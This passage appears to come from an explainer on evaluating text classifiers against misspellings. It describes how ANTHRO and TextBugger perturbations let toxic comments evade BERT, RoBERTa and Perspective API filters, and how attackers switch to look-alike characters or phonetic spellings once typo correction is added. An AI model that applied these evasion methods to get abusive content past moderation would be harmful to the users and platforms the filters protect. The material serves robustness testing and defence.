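| Source of the misspellings | Found on Reddit | Found in 34 million news comments |
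|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO, which collects misspellings written by people | 82.4% | 55.7% |
| TextBugger, which imitates typos | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| VIPER, which adds accents to letters | 3.2% | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug, in a version that uses look-alike characters | 0% | 0.27% |

ANTHRO, Le and colleagues' own program, takes all its strings from human writing, yet almost half of them were missing from the news comments. A string's absence from a collection, even one of 34 million comments, is therefore weak evidence that nobody would type it. Finding a string in the collection is also weak evidence that people type it often.

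### Misspellings that people write on purpose

ANTHRO draws on more than 600,000 misspellings that Le and colleagues collected from 18.3 million texts, including tweets, Wikipedia discussions, Reddit comments and search queries. They chose sources with many abusive texts because people often disguise words when they expect a filter. The program gives each word a code for its sound, treating "0" as "o" and "@" as "a", then looks for words with the same code and similar spelling. It finds "mor0ns" for "morons" and "republikan" for "republican", as well as stretched words such as "diiirty".

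People wrote these strings, but many of the misspellings are deliberate, so they don't count as natural noise. The writer of "mor0ns" knows the standard spelling and typed the zero on purpose. However, the method can't separate disguised words from slips, and a doubled letter could be either. Testing a chatbot on a collection like this would misrepresent how well it handles ordinary users' typos.

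Adversarial character changes are well suited to testing content filters. Le and colleagues used ANTHRO to change toxic comments until classifiers based on BERT and RoBERTa no longer flagged them. Before classifying the changed text, they ran it through programs that remove accents, replace look-alike characters and correct spelling. ANTHRO still succeeded 73.7% of the time, compared with 66.3% for TextBugger. The spelling corrector reduced TextBugger's success rate by 14.7 percentage points but ANTHRO's by only 7.5, probably because the corrector is designed for ordinary typos.

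Readers comparing the two programs' texts more often thought ANTHRO's were written by a human. They preferred "faiilure" to "faioure", for example, and some relied on spellings they had seen on Reddit or YouTube. The comparison didn't include untouched comments, so it shows only which program's texts looked more human.

Le and colleagues also tested Google's Perspective API, a service that flags toxic comments. When they replaced a random half of the words in each sentence with misspellings written by people, its precision fell from 0.95 to 0.82. When a search chose the replacements to mislead the service, precision fell to 0.12. The loss thus depended mainly on how the misspellings were selected, although the search could also use TextBugger's edits, which may explain part of the difference.

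### Matching the test to the purpose

| Purpose | Errors to use | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Average use: how much do typical users lose? | Human errors, or a noise model fitted to them, at a realistic rate and chosen without looking at the model's answers | Average loss |
| Worst case: can a few plausible typos cause a failure? | A search of a stated set of edits, run on the model under test | Share of questions answered correctly in every version tried, with the number of tries |
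| Deliberate opponent: can someone get past a filter? | A search that includes deliberate misspellings and adapts to the defences | Success rate against the defended system, with the number of attempts allowed |

A worst-case test makes sense when one wrong answer could have serious consequences, or when a developer wants examples of failures to fix. It is more informative if the misspelled versions it tries come from a noise model fitted to people's typing errors. A tester could draw 50 such versions of each question and report how many questions fail at least once in one, ten and 50 draws. The first figure estimates the average failure rate for questions with typos, and the other two show how quickly failures turn up over repeated attempts. A question that fails in one draw out of 50 deserves less attention than one that fails in 25.

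A test of deliberate attacks should limit the number of attempts, since a spammer may be able to query a filter only a few times before someone blocks the account. It should also let the attacker adapt to defenses. Pruthi and colleagues put a word-recognition model in front of BERT, which raised its accuracy under their one-letter attack from 45.8% to 75.0%. In *BERT-Defense*, Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021) later found that the same approach performed poorly on a benchmark that included look-alike characters, phonetic spellings and missing spaces. An attacker who learns that a filter repairs ordinary typos can switch to one of these other changes.
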